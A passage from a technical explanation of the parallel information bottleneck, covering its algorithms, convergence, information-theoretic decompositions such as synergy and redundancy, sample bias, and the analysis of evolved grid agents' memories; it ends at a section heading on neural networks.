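Using the wrong r overstates the storage, and using the wrong q understates the captured information, so F is never below the true objective. The two are equal when r and q are correct. If we start with the correct r and q and hold them and T2 fixed, the update equation gives the mapping p(t1|m) that minimizes F. An update therefore lowers F or leaves it unchanged. Since F started equal to the objective, and the new objective is at or below the new F, the score can't rise from one update to the next. It also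 can't fall below −β I(M;Y), so it must converge. The falling scores in the last table are consistent with this.

The argument depends on holding T2 fixed. If both components change simultaneously, the new T1 is the best response to the old T2, and the score may go up. Friedman and colleagues had no proof that simultaneous updates converge, although such updates converged in all their experiments. If T1 and T2 start with identical mappings, simultaneous updates also keep them identical, because both follow the same equations. When the components are updated one at a time, the second update takes the change in the first into account.

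Neither version guarantees the best solution. A stationary point may be a local minimum with a much better one elsewhere, which is why Friedman and colleagues call their annealing procedure heuristic. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem entirely, because Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) prove in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* that computing the best score of the ordinary bottleneck is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every dataset in time polynomial in the size of the data. Their proof turns a classic hard problem, finding a group of k points in a network that are all linked to each other, into a bottleneck problem whose best score shows whether such a group exists. The result holds at any fixed rational β above 1. Guaranteeing even an approximate score is hard if the permitted error shrinks slightly faster than one over the number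 of states.

The parallel bottleneck has the same difficulty. If the components may have any number of values, one large component can always replace two, so the best score under the β objective is the same as in the ordinary bottleneck. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many particular cases are easy. Bruno and Vaccaro list several kinds of data with exact solutions, including all data whose target is an exact function of the compressed variable, such as the four-state memory with Y = M. For other data, the usual precaution is to run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the solution with the lowest score, which makes a poor solution less likely but doesn't rule it out.

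### When values split

The two copies of a value collapse back together until β rises past a critical point, after which they move apart. In the four-state memory, this happens because each update multiplies the small differences between the copies by β while the components still store almost nothing. The random tilt from step 2 therefore shrinks by a tenth with every update at β = 0.9 and grows by a tenth at β = 1.1.

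For a general target Y, *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* derives the critical point from ρ, the largest correlation that can be obtained by assigning a number to each state of M and each value of Y. The first split comes at β = 1/ρ². The two linked coins, which match 80% of the time, have a correlation of 0.6, so their threshold is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. This is the value at which the bottleneck began to store something about them. When Y = M, the correlation and the threshold are both 1. While both components are constant, optimizing each one is the ordinary bottleneck problem, so the first split in the parallel version has the same threshold. After that, the relevant correlation for T1 is the one that remains once T2 is known.

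Suppose Y gives the correct colour 90% of the time and, independently, the correct half 80% of the time. The colour then has a threshold of 1/0.64, about 1.6, and the half has one of 2.8. When β is between these values, only the colour is worth storing, so annealing can find the colour before the half. With Y = M, both thresholds are 1, so raising β does not find the distinctions in any particular order, and which ones the components capture depends on the random tilts. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk show that much the same happens when Y is very nearly an exact function of the compressed variable, because almost all the change then occurs within a narrow range of β.

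Convergence is slowest close to a critical point. In the four-state memory, a difference between copies takes about 70 updates to double at β = 1.01, but fewer than two at β = 1.5. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) describes this "critical slowing down" for the ordinary bottleneck, where the number of iterations grows without limit as β approaches a split. A program that stops when the changes become small can therefore miss a split that has just become possible.

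Friedman and colleagues tested the tree of splits on a table they had built with six natural groups among its 80 rows and three among its 20 columns. They used a related method, the symmetric bottleneck, in which one component compresses the rows and the other compresses the columns. The first split gave two row groups and two column groups, the second gave four and three, and the third gave the correct six and three. Later splits added practically no information, and Friedman and colleagues attributed them to overfitting, meaning that the groups had begun to follow chance irregularities in the table. Such a levelling-off in information is one sign that a component has enough values.

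Deja uses annealing differently, to group people by their survey answers. The program steps through 50 values of β from 0.5 to 3,000, each about 19% higher than the last. By the end, each set of answers belongs to only one group. Deja chooses the number of groups beforehand and keeps the solution with that number, so the number of groups is the real setting and β only guides the search.

In the four-state memory, the splitting can also stop on its own. Once T1 holds the half and T2 the colour, step 2 still divides "north" into two slightly different copies. The states within "north" differ only in colour, which T2 already supplies, so the copies merge at the next update whatever β is. But the algorithm must first separate half from colour, and a run that starts with four values per component may instead settle on a T1 that copies M.

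### Merging values from the bottom up

Slonim and colleagues proposed an algorithm that works in the opposite direction. It starts with as many values as possible, usually one for each state of M in every component, and keeps β fixed. At each step it merges the two values of the same component whose merger harms the objective least. It continues until each component has one value. The sequence of mergers again gives a tree for each component, from which the user can read off a solution with any number of values that occurred along the way.

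The cost of a merger has a simple form. Suppose the program is about to merge two values of T1 into a new value t, and each state belongs to exactly one value. The cost is

p(t) · [average over T2 of JS − β⁻¹ H(Π)].

JS is the **Jensen–Shannon divergence** between the two forecasts made from each old value together with t2. It is the weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the forecasts from their weighted mean, using the same weights for both averages. It is zero when the forecasts agree. Π denotes the shares of the two old values in the new one, and H(Π) is the entropy of those shares. The first term is thus the information about Y that the merger loses, given T2, and the second is the storage it saves in bits, multiplied by β⁻¹.

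Because the formula involves only the probabilities of the two values being merged, the program does not need to recompute the whole objective for each candidate merger. With the 72 leukaemia samples, each component has 2,556 possible first mergers. After each merger, the formula's results for most of the other pairs stay the same, so the program has to update only a few of them.

The method is simpler than annealing. It needs no random tilts and no test for splits, which Slonim and colleagues call "usually rather tricky", and it always gives the same result on the same data. However, its running time grows faster than linearly with the number of states. It also normally gives hard partitions, which need not satisfy the equations for the best soft mappings, and it is greedy, so it never undoes a merger that later turns out to be a mistake.

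The four-state memory shows how badly greedy merging can fail. Suppose both components start as full copies of M and β⁻¹ is small but positive. At first, no merger in either component loses information, because the other component still identifies the state. All first mergers therefore tie. Say the program joins the two northern states in T1, which saves 0.5 bits of storage. Joining the two southern states next would lead towards the clean split and save another 0.5 bits. But adding one southern state to the northern pair saves 0.69 bits, again without loss, so the program does that instead. The last merger in T1 saves 0.81 bits and leaves T1 constant, while T2 is still a full copy of M.

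Requiring T1 to keep at least two values still doesn't produce the split. T1 stops with three states in one value and one in the other, and the mergers move to T2. In the end, T1 and T2 together identify two of the four states but can't distinguish the other two. They capture 1.5 bits instead of 2, and at β = 2 they score −1.38, compared with −2 for the split. With β⁻¹ = 0, the setting that Slonim and colleagues used for the leukaemia samples, the score includes no penalty for storage. The early mergers in this example then leave the score unchanged, so the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties.

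Exact ties are less of a problem once the components have become coarse and real differences between forecasts decide the mergers. Slonim and colleagues report good results on documents and gene data. They also suggest using the merged partitions as a starting point for soft ones, which they call "reverse annealing". Any result of the merging algorithm can serve as a first guess for the update equations if a little noise replaces its zeros. The updates can then only improve on the score of that noisy starting point. For the failed four-state pair, an easier remedy is to compare its score with those of a few annealing runs, since the same objective applies to solutions from either method.

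## How much information do the components keep, and how much is lost?

The score from the previous section can rank two solutions at the same β, but it combines how much the components store with how much information they keep about Y. We need to measure the information about Y separately to judge whether a split has kept what mattered.

### Captured and lost information

The captured information, I(T1,T2;Y), cannot exceed I(M;Y), and the lost information is the difference between them. The proof of the data-processing inequality gives its size, with the pair (T1,T2) in place of the single variable T:

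**I(M;Y) − I(T1,T2;Y) = I(M;Y|T1,T2).**

The loss is zero exactly when M and Y are conditionally independent given the components, which means M provides no information about Y beyond what the components give.

The loss is also an average over internal states:

I(M;Y|T1,T2) = Σ p(m,t1,t2) D(p(y|m) || p(y|t1,t2)).

This is the average of the distance d in the update equations, converted to bits. Computing the sum separately for each m shows which internal states account for the loss.

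In the earlier four-state memory example, if Y gives the correct colour 90% of the time and, independently, the correct half 80% of the time, then M carries 0.81 bits about Y, with 0.53 from the colour and 0.28 from the half. A single component that holds the colour keeps 0.53 bits, or 66%, and loses the other 0.28.

### The information curve

An **information curve** plots captured information against storage as β rises. Friedman and colleagues plot the share of the information in M that a component keeps on the horizontal axis and the share of I(M;Y) that it captures on the vertical axis. For a pair of components, the sum I(T1;M) + I(T2;M) is a natural horizontal axis because, unlike joint storage, it counts information twice when both components keep it.

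The curve starts at zero and flattens as it rises. Suppose we find the best solution at β and again at a larger value β′. Each solution scores at least as well as the other at its own setting. Writing out these two inequalities and combining them gives

1/β′ ≤ (extra captured information) / (extra cost) ≤ 1/β.

The method stores another bit only if that bit adds enough information about Y, and the amount required falls as β grows. *How many clusters?*, by Still and Bialek, gives the limiting case for the ordinary bottleneck, where the curve of information about Y against information stored has a slope of exactly 1/β at any point.

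The linked coins follow this pattern. Each of the first 0.23 bits stored gives information about the other coin at a rate of 0.35 bits per bit, while the last 0.30 bits give only 0.20 per bit. When Y is an exact function of M, the ideal curve for a single component instead rises with slope 1 until it reaches I(M;Y), then stays level.

Friedman and colleagues mark each split on the curve with a circle. After a split, the curve rises by the extra information the new distinction captures and moves right by the number of bits used to store it. In the noisy half-and-colour example, a component that fully stores the colour brings the curve to 1 bit stored and 0.53 captured. Adding the half brings it to 2 bits stored and 0.81 captured. Any further split would move the curve to the right without raising it.

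A component's curve can also rise when that component gains no new value. In the test with the 80-by-20 table, the third split divided only row clusters, but the column clusters also became more informative about the rows. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to the finer row clusters, through which the column clusters predict the rows.

### Two partitions of the same words

Friedman and colleagues tested the parallel bottleneck on about 20,000 articles from 20 online discussion groups. They removed headers, very common words and anything containing digits or symbols. From the remaining words, they kept the 300 that contributed most to the mutual information between word and group. M is the word at a random position in these articles, and Y is the group the article came from. The percentages below refer only to the 300 chosen words, so information in the discarded words does not count as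 lost.

The β objective was minimised by annealing, and after the second split each component had four values. T1 alone kept 38% of the information about the group and T2 alone kept 20%, but together they kept almost 80%.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that "only 8 word-clusters" are enough to preserve most of the information, but that count understates how many distinctions the clusters can make. They form two components with four values each, which together can distinguish up to 16 cells and store up to 4 bits, whereas one component with eight values can store at most 3. The fair comparison is therefore with one component of 16 values, which can always capture at least as much as the pair. In a separate run of the symmetric bottleneck on the same data, 16 word clusters also preserved most of the information. The parallel version leaves a person with eight clusters to interpret instead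 of 16, but it doesn't reduce the number of distinctions.

In the leukaemia experiment of Slonim and colleagues, a pair of two-valued components together kept 21% of the information about the genes. When the two components had four values each, each kept only about 15% on its own. A single four-valued component could keep at least 21%, so this result does not show that two small components can keep more information than a single larger one. The four-valued components probably kept less because the algorithm had chosen each to complement the other rather than to do well alone.

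### Why the whole can exceed the parts

In the newsgroup experiment, 38% and 20% add up to 58%, about 22 percentage points short of what the pair captured. An identity accounts for the difference. By the definition of conditional mutual information,

I(T1,T2;Y) = I(T1;Y) + I(T2;Y|T1).

The information that T1 and Y jointly give about T2 can also be split in two ways:

I(T2;T1) + I(T2;Y|T1) = I(T2;Y) + I(T1;T2|Y).

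Solving this for I(T2;Y|T1) and substituting gives

**I(T1,T2;Y) = I(T1;Y) + I(T2;Y) − I(T1;T2) + I(T1;T2|Y).**

Overlap between the components reduces the information they capture together, because adding up what each captures counts the shared information twice. Dependence between them when Y is known increases the information they capture together. In the newsgroup data, the increase must exceed the reduction by about 22 points, so the two word partitions are more strongly related within a discussion group than across all the groups. This can happen if each group's typical words fall into a few of the 16 cells. Someone who knows the group and the value of T1 can then often guess T2, even if T1 alone is little help in guessing it.

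If the components are independent, the overlap is zero and only the positive term remains:

I(T1,T2;Y) = I(T1;Y) + I(T2;Y) + I(T1;T2|Y).

Independent components together carry at least as much information about Y as the sum of what each carries alone, because I(T1;T2|Y) cannot be negative. The two amounts are equal only if the components are also independent given Y. The noisy half and colour meet this condition, so the pair captures exactly the sum of their 0.53 and 0.28 bits.

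The opposite extreme is the agent that moves left from northern odd and southern even cells, and right from the others. This rule is an **exclusive-or**, so the move depends only on whether the two features match in a particular way. Here T1 is the cell's half (north or south) and T2 is its colour (odd or even).

| | Odd | Even |
|---|---|---|
| North | left | right |
| South | right | left |

Each row and each column has one left and one right, so I(T1;Y) = I(T2;Y) = 0, while I(T1,T2;Y) = 1 bit. That bit comes entirely from the I(T1;T2|Y) term in the identity, because once we know which way the agent moved, the half determines the colour.

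So components can be independent without being separately interpretable. A researcher who tested these two one at a time would find that neither is relevant to the move, and would discard all the information about it. The newsgroup components show the same effect more weakly. T2 contributes 20 points alone but about 42 when added to T1, and T1 contributes 38 alone but about 60 when added to T2.

Whether such a surplus is possible depends on Y. When Y = M, the components are conditionally independent given Y by construction, so I(T1;T2|Y) is zero and the pair can't capture more information about Y than the sum of what each component captures alone. The same is true when Y is the input and M is an exact function of it. A surplus can appear only when Y leaves some uncertainty about M, as when Y is a discussion group and M is a word, or Y is a move and M is a memory state. Both objectives allow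 a surplus because they reward only what the components capture jointly.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

A pair's **synergy** is the information its two components carry together minus the sum of what each carries alone. Because this is a net figure, a synergy of zero could mean that each component contributes separately, or that some information is present in both and an equal amount is available only when they are combined.

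**Partial information decomposition**, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, tries to separate these cases. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two letters. If one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither conveys the message alone, so the information is synergistic. If both contain the same plain text, the information is redundant. Information that only one letter contains is unique to that letter.

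For two components, the decomposition divides the captured information into four parts, which must satisfy three equations:

- I(T1;Y) = unique to T1 + redundant
- I(T2;Y) = unique to T2 + redundant
- I(T1,T2;Y) = unique to T1 + unique to T2 + redundant + synergistic

Subtracting the first two lines from the third shows that the net synergy is the synergistic part minus the redundant part. But three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so every version of the decomposition needs an additional definition, usually of redundancy.

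How much depends on that definition? Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, derive the range open to any decomposition without negative parts. Applied to the newsgroup figures, with "almost 80%" taken as 80, their bounds give the following percentages of I(M;Y):

| Part | Least possible redundancy | Most possible redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 20 |
| Unique to T1 | 38 | 18 |
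| Unique to T2 | 20 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 22 | 42 |

In every such decomposition, at least 22 points are synergistic and at least 18 are unique to T1. Whether T2 has any unique information depends on how unique information is defined. In the exclusive-or case, the only possible decomposition consists entirely of 1 bit of synergistic information, because neither component alone has any information that could be redundant.

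Proposed measures of redundancy give values across the available range. If the agent signals only in the northern odd state, the half and the colour each carry 0.31 bits about the signal, and together they carry 0.81. Van Santen and colleagues report that the redundant part is 0 bits under one measure, 0.08 under another and 0.31 under three more. They regard both 0 and 0.31 as defensible. The three mutual informations alone do not determine whether the 0.31 bits in each component have the same content.

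Much of the disagreement started with an even simpler case, in which the sources are two independent bits and the target is a copy of both, exactly like the half and colour of the four-state memory with Y = M. Williams and Beer's original measure assigns 1 bit of redundancy to this pair, although the bits are independent. Critics found that absurd and proposed replacements, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus. Some replacements have the opposite problem. Banerjee (2014), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*, examines a measure based on what one could compute exactly from either source alone. In his example of two variables that share one bit, the common part drops from 1 bit to 0 as soon as there is any noise in the relation.

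A perfect definition of the parts may not exist. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that three properties of ordinary mutual information cannot all hold for the parts: no part is negative, information about a pair of targets equals the information about one plus the information about the other given the first, and relabelling values changes nothing. The decomposition also becomes unwieldy with more components. Three components give 18 parts but only seven equations, and four give 166 parts but only 15 equations.

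For most uses of the parallel bottleneck, reporting I(T1;Y), I(T2;Y), I(T1,T2;Y) and the overlap is safer, because none of them needs a disputed definition. If an argument depends on redundancy or unique information, the bounds show how much of the argument still holds under a different measure.

### Choosing the settings on finite data

If we knew the true distribution, no single value of β would be correct. As Still and Bialek point out for the ordinary bottleneck, more clusters always give a more detailed description, and the user decides how much detail justifies the added complexity. With a finite sample, however, extra detail beyond some limit describes only random variation in the sample.

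The difficulty is that mutual information estimated from observed frequencies is too high on average. Even if T and Y are unrelated, a sample will contain some accidental association. For N independent observations and clusters fixed in advance, the excess is roughly

(values of T − 1) × (values of Y − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 20 values of Y and 1,000 observations, a four-valued component with no information about Y will appear to have about 0.04 bits. A pair of such components has 16 possible combinations of values and will appear to have about 0.21 bits. Noise alone therefore makes the pair appear to have 0.12 bits of synergy, which is information beyond the sum of its parts.

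Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found the same imbalance in simulated neurons. The bias in the synergistic part grew with the square of the number of values per neuron, while the bias in redundancy grew at most in proportion to it. In some simulations with few trials, uncorrected estimates put synergy above redundancy when the true order was the reverse. They tested two main corrections:

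- **Shuffling** pairs the components with randomly reordered values of Y, which destroys any real relation, and subtracts the information that still appears.
- **Extrapolation** repeats the estimate on half and on a quarter of the data, fits a curve to the way the estimate changes with sample size, and projects it to unlimited data.

For discrete data with enough samples, estimates of synergy tended to be slightly too low with shuffling and slightly too high with extrapolation, so a weighted combination of the two worked best. Both corrections were reliable when there were more than four times as many observations as cells in the full table of Y, T1 and T2. For 20 groups and two four-valued components, that means more than 4 × 20 × 4 × 4 = 1,280 observations.

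Still and Bialek choose the number of clusters by subtracting the expected bias from the information that the clusters capture in the sample. The uncorrected information keeps rising as clusters are added, but the corrected information peaks at the largest number of clusters that the data can support. They tested this on 50 objects of five kinds. The peak was at five clusters with 200 or more observations per object, and at four with 100. In another test, with less data and kinds that were more alike, the errors were always towards too few clusters. For points scattered around a ring, which has no true number of clusters, the peak moved from a few clusters to about 25 as the sample grew. The peak therefore indicates how many clusters the data can resolve, which need not be the number of real groups.

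For the parallel bottleneck, the amount of data needed depends on the number of cells, which is the product of the number of values each component can take. Two four-valued components need about as much data as one component with 16 values, and each additional two-valued component doubles the number of cells.

These formulas treat the clusters as given. A program that searches for informative clusters in the same sample will also find accidental patterns, which makes the bias larger. One remedy is to shuffle Y and rerun the whole procedure, including the search, so that the baseline includes the bias from searching.

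Another is to hold some data back. The program learns the mappings and the forecasts q(y|t1,t2) from one part of the data. It then assigns values of T1 and T2 to the internal states in the other part, and averages

log₂ [q(y|t1,t2) / p(y)]

over the held-out observations. If p(y) is accurate, this average falls short of the true captured information by the average divergence between the true forecasts and the learned ones. It therefore tends to err on the low side, whereas the estimate from the training data errs on the high side. (The forecasts need a little smoothing, because a single held-out value that the program had given zero probability would make the average minus infinity.) A split that follows a real distinction raises the held-out figure. A split that only fits noise raises the training figure and usually lowers the held-out one.

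In practice, β and the number of values each component can take both limit how much information the components keep. A user who knows how much information about Y each additional stored bit must provide can set β directly, since 1/β is that minimum. Otherwise, the user can set β high and use results on held-out data to choose the number of values.

The number of components is a separate choice. The same 16 cells could belong to one component with 16 values, two components with four values each, or four components with two values each. Merging components into larger ones loses no information, so dividing the same cells among more components can never increase the maximum information captured. Splitting one component into two does little harm if the pair keeps nearly as much information as the single component and its overlap is close to zero.

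It is hard to judge from a small sample how close the overlap is to zero. The eight-state memory with the probabilities of Bédard's horses has no exact split into two independent, non-constant readouts. But if one readout separates the four likely states from the four unlikely ones, and the other pairs each likely state with an unlikely one, the two overlap by only 0.02 bits. With 100 observations, independent readouts of the same sizes would appear to overlap by roughly that much, so 100 observations are too few to distinguish a nearly independent split from an exactly independent one.

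## What did factoring show about the memory of evolved agents?

The grid agents' memory is small enough to study completely. Anyone with the controller can start it from every cell as often as necessary, which avoids the small-sample problem that arises elsewhere. Klyubin and colleagues evolved these memories in 2004 and noticed separable parts by looking at maps. In 2007, Klyubin deliberately split such memories into parts.

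### The controller and its evolution

The strength of the signal is 1/d² at distance d from the source, and 2 at the source. The sensor has four possible readings, one for each adjacent cell, and the agent can move to any of these cells. The controller is a **finite-state automaton**, which here is a lookup table. For each combination of sensor reading and memory state, the table gives one move and the next memory state. With eight memory states, the table has 32 entries, each with 32 possible contents, so there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible controllers.

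Klyubin and colleagues searched this space with a very small population, starting from five random tables. In each generation, they kept the five best tables and made five mutated copies of each. Each mutation replaced a random entry with random contents. The maximum number of mutations per copy rose from 1 to 20 over twenty generations and then reset to 1, so the search alternated between small and large changes.

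The fitness of a controller was I(R0;Mt), the information that its memory after t moves, Mt, held about the starting cell R0. Every run began in the same memory state, so any information the memory held about the starting cell had to come through the sensor. The fitness did not reward reaching the source or having separable parts.

The evolved tables are deterministic. Möller and Polani (2023), who set agents the same task in *Emergence of common concepts, symmetries and conformity in agent groups*, explain that this restriction matters little because randomness in the controller tends to reduce the information it takes in, so the optimisation would remove the randomness anyway.

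### How close the memories came to the limit

Klyubin and colleagues evolved two populations of agents. In one, the agent always had to move where the sensor pointed, so evolution could change only the memory updates. In the other, evolution could also change the moves. The comparison used five moves, 1,000 generations and a 5-by-5 square, which gives the starting cell 4.64 bits of entropy.

For the gradient-following agents, the ordinary information bottleneck gives an upper limit on how much information the final memory can hold about the starting cell. These agents' paths do not depend on their memory, so the probabilities of the sequences of readings are the same for every controller. Klyubin and colleagues looked for the mapping from whole sequences to a given number of values that kept the most information about the starting cell, the relevance variable. A gradient-following controller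 with that many states cannot exceed this limit, because its final memory comes from the same readings, but it may fall short because it receives the readings one at a time and has to fit everything it remembers between them into the same few states.

The agents that could choose their moves clearly did better than the gradient followers. Choosing a move also means choosing the next reading. For example, an agent north of the source can step sideways until the sensor changes direction, and learn something about how far north it was from the number of steps. The argument for the upper limit does not cover such agents, although the results suggested that the limit may hold for them too.

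### Factorial codes in the maps

To get larger maps, Klyubin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 11-by-11 square and fifteen moves. They drew maps for some of the best controllers with two, three, four and eight states, from both populations. For most starting cells, the controller almost always ended in one particular state, so the states divided the square into regions with nearly sharp borders.

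Some of these memories were **factorial codes**, meaning that their parts were independent and each represented a different feature of the position. Klyubin and colleagues give two examples of such features, both from an eight-state, gradient-following controller. One is whether the starting cell is in the northern or southern half, and the other is the cell's checkerboard colour. On an 11-by-11 square, these features are almost perfectly independent. If the middle row counts as north, knowing the half gives less than 0.0001 bits about the colour.

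The agent's movement makes colour available to remember, because every move takes it to a cell of the other colour. A gradient follower reaches the source within ten moves and then steps back and forth between the source and a neighbouring cell. After fifteen moves, whether it is on the source or beside it depends only on the colour of its starting cell. The sensor readings also differ between the two positions. Beside the source, the sensor always points back to it, while on the source all four neighbours tie and the direction is random. Once the agent has arrived, two consecutive readings that are not opposites therefore mean that it has just stepped back onto the source.

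The independence of the parts is not very remarkable for a memory that uses its states efficiently. Möller and Polani's eight-state agent held 2.906 of a possible 3 bits of information about its starting cell, so the entropy of its memory must be at least 2.906 bits. If we number the eight states in any order and write the numbers as three binary digits, the separate entropies of the digits add up to at most 3 bits, so their multi-information is at most 3 − 2.906 = 0.094 bits. There are 840 ways to do this, even if we treat numberings that differ only in the order of the digits or in swaps of 0 and 1 as the same, and the digits are nearly independent in all of them.

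Selecting for information thus produces nearly independent components as a by-product. Klyubin and colleagues draw a parallel with earlier work on networks of neurons, in which maximising transmitted information also led to factorial codes.

The simple meanings of the parts are more informative than their independence, but they can also appear by chance. Eight states can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and a person who looks through all of them will often find a group that resembles half of the square. The checkerboard is less likely to appear by chance, because a group of states can cover exactly the cells of one colour only if each state's map is already limited to that colour. Klyubin and colleagues did not report a numerical measure of overlap or how many of their controllers had such codes.

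### Factoring space and time

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Representations of Space and Time in the Maximization of Information Flow*, again evolved finite-state controllers and used information theory to analyse how they represented space and time. According to the summary of this line of work in Capdepuy (2010), *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, Klyubin first evolved one kind of memory to capture the starting position and another to capture the current time within a run of fifteen steps. Klyubin then split each memory variable into several that were "as independent from each other as possible".

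For space, the parts could form different coordinate systems. In Capdepuy's example, one part distinguished the upper left of the square from the lower right, and the other the upper right from the lower left. For time, one part recorded whether the step was odd or even, and the other how close it was to the beginning or end of the run.

Capdepuy's summary leaves out the relevance variable, the algorithm and how much information the split lost. The method was probably the parallel information bottleneck, because its aim matches the description and the 2007 paper by Klyubin and colleagues cites the paper in which Friedman and colleagues introduced it.

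The diagonal parts are easy to reproduce by hand. The sensor divides the square along its diagonals into northern, eastern, southern and western triangles, and the four-state agent that Möller and Polani show had much the same map. If the four triangles are equally likely, there are three ways to split them two against two:

| Split | One value | Other value |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left or lower right | north, west | south, east |
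| Upper right or lower left | north, east | south, west |
| Vertical or horizontal | north, south | east, west |

Any two of these splits are independent and together identify the triangle. The objective gives all three pairs the same score, though a person would probably prefer the first two rows because they work like a pair of coordinates.

The parts found for time are like the binary digits of a clock. If we number the moments of a run from 0 to 15 in binary, the last digit shows whether a moment is odd or even, and the first shows whether it falls in the earlier or later half of the run. Each half contains four odd and four even moments, so these two digits are exactly independent. A controller can maintain the odd-or-even part very easily, since it needs only two states that alternate at every step and no sensor input.

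### An illustration with eight states

This invented example shows how to run the method on such a memory, and its numbers are not results from any of these papers. The memory's eight states stand for eight equally likely compass sectors, ordered north, north-east, east and so on, much like the triangles and diagonals in the maps of Möller and Polani's eight-state agent. The final state gives the correct starting sector 99% of the time and one of the two neighbouring sectors otherwise.

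1. **Record the joint distribution.** Start the controller from every cell, repeating each start because the sensor breaks ties at random, and count how often each final state occurs. In this example the counts would give I(M;Y) = 2.91 bits, where Y is the starting sector.
2. **Choose the relevance variable.** With Y = M, any two memory states are equally different. With the starting sector as Y, neighbouring states are slightly more alike, because the agent sometimes confuses them.
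3. **Choose the number of values.** If T1 has two values and T2 has four, every arrangement of the eight states in a two-by-four table keeps all 2.91 bits with no overlap, and the result depends on the random tilts at the start. If each component has two values, there are only four combinations. The method then has to merge states, and the choice of Y starts to matter.
4. **Anneal from several random starts.** At a large β the mappings become practically hard, and each combination of values stands for two states.
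5. **Compare the solutions.** There are 315 ways to put eight states into a two-by-two table with two states in each cell. In all of them the components store 2 bits and have no overlap. Those that merge neighbouring sectors capture 1.95 bits, while those that merge only sectors further apart capture about 1.91. Six arrangements tie for the best score.
6. **Draw the maps.** Shade each sector by its probability given each value of T1, and then do the same for T2. In one of the six best arrangements, T1 separates the four sectors from north to south-east from the rest, and T2 separates the four from east to south-west from the rest. Each component then marks off half of the square.
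7. **Check the loss.** The pair loses nearly 1 bit, which is mainly the distinction between the two neighbouring sectors in each cell. A third component with two values can recover it.

The difference between a good and a bad arrangement in step 5 is less than 0.05 bits, and a more accurate memory would make it smaller. With no confusion between sectors, the 315 arrangements would tie, so in this example the method finds coherent regions because of the memory's errors.

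### Different agents, different memories

Factoring describes one agent's memory, and another agent with the same score may have a different memory. For example, rotating a map by 90 degrees leaves its information about the starting cell unchanged. Möller and Polani optimised four six-state agents separately and obtained four different maps, which generally differed most in the diagonal cells.

They then computed a single variable that shares as much information as possible with all the agents' memories, with a penalty on its information about the starting cell. This reverses the direction of factoring, going from many memories to one variable. For eight agents with four states each, the common variable used nine of its sixteen available values. One of the nine stood for the centre of the square, which no individual agent in any of their experiments had singled out. A component that appears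 in only one agent may be a quirk of that agent, so it is worth factoring several agents.

*Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with this variation by averaging maps from five independently trained agents over a grid of positions and times. The study examines whether the memory of a planning agent, trained by reinforcement learning, retains the causal structure of its surroundings. The preferred actions led towards regions with more information, most visibly along the diagonal arms of a light cone, the boundary of what a signal can reach at the speed of light. The maps can be averaged because they all assign values to the same grid points. Memory states can't be averaged this way because their numbering is arbitrary, so state 3 in one agent need not correspond to state 3 in another.

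### Information beyond the sensors

A memory can also carry information about the world simply because it copies the current sensor reading. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013), in *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, do not count this as representation. Their measure is

I(X;M|S),

the information that the internal state M gives about the world X for someone who already knows the current sensor reading S. They use a digital camera as an example. Its internal state depends entirely on its sensor, so the measure is zero however detailed the picture is.

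The gradient followers on the grid are at the other extreme. After fifteen moves they are stepping on and off the source, and the direction of the current reading contains no information about their starting cell, so all the information their memory holds about that cell counts as representation.

Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and the agent had four upward-looking sensors with a gap in the middle. Only three of the eight possible readings identified the block on their own, so the agent had to combine readings from different times. Each controller had four sensor nodes, two motor output nodes and ten internal nodes. In 200 runs the nodes formed a neural network, and in another 200 they were connected by logic gates.

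After 10,000 generations, 18 of the logic-gate runs had produced a controller that handled all 80 test cases correctly, while the best neural network handled 77. Representation rose on average in both kinds of controller. Across the finished runs, it correlated with success only in the logic-gate controllers, where the rank correlation was 0.55. For the neural networks it was −0.10, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that the neural networks had more difficulty forming memories. In both kinds of controller, the internal state held more information about the world two updates earlier than about the present. This makes sense because the agent needs at least two readings to tell which way a block is moving.

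To find out what the controllers represented, Marstaller and colleagues described the world with four yes-or-no features: whether a sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was small or large, and which way it was moving. They then computed the measure for each feature and each node. Some nodes mostly represented one feature, and others represented several. They also note that a pair of nodes can represent more about a feature than the two nodes do separately. Finding the best combination would require searching over groups of nodes, and the twelve internal and motor nodes alone form 4,095 groups.

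To use the measure, experimenters must therefore first choose the features, which Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge as a bias, and then look for them in the architecture's nodes. The parallel bottleneck doesn't need a list of separate features, and its components don't have to correspond to nodes, since a component can depend on all twelve at once. Unlike the measure, however, the parallel bottleneck does not distinguish memory from a copy of the current reading.

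Conditioning on the sensor also makes the measure include synergy between memory and sensor. For example, if a node stores the block's previous position, neither that position nor the current sensor reading might be enough on its own to reveal the direction of motion, but the measure attributes to the node the information they provide together.

Adding an arrow from S to Y in the prediction graph combines the two approaches. The target sum becomes I(T1,T2,S;Y), which equals I(S;Y) + I(T1,T2;Y|S). The data fix the first term, so the method can improve only the second, which measures the information about Y that the components add to the current reading.

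## How can the method be applied to a neural network?

The algorithms described so far work on tables with one row per memory state. A network layer has no such table, because its state is a list of real numbers, often thousands of them. The objective still applies, but neural networks must replace the tables of mappings and forecasts, and some information terms become infinite unless the user adds noise or rounds the numbers.

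### Why tables fail

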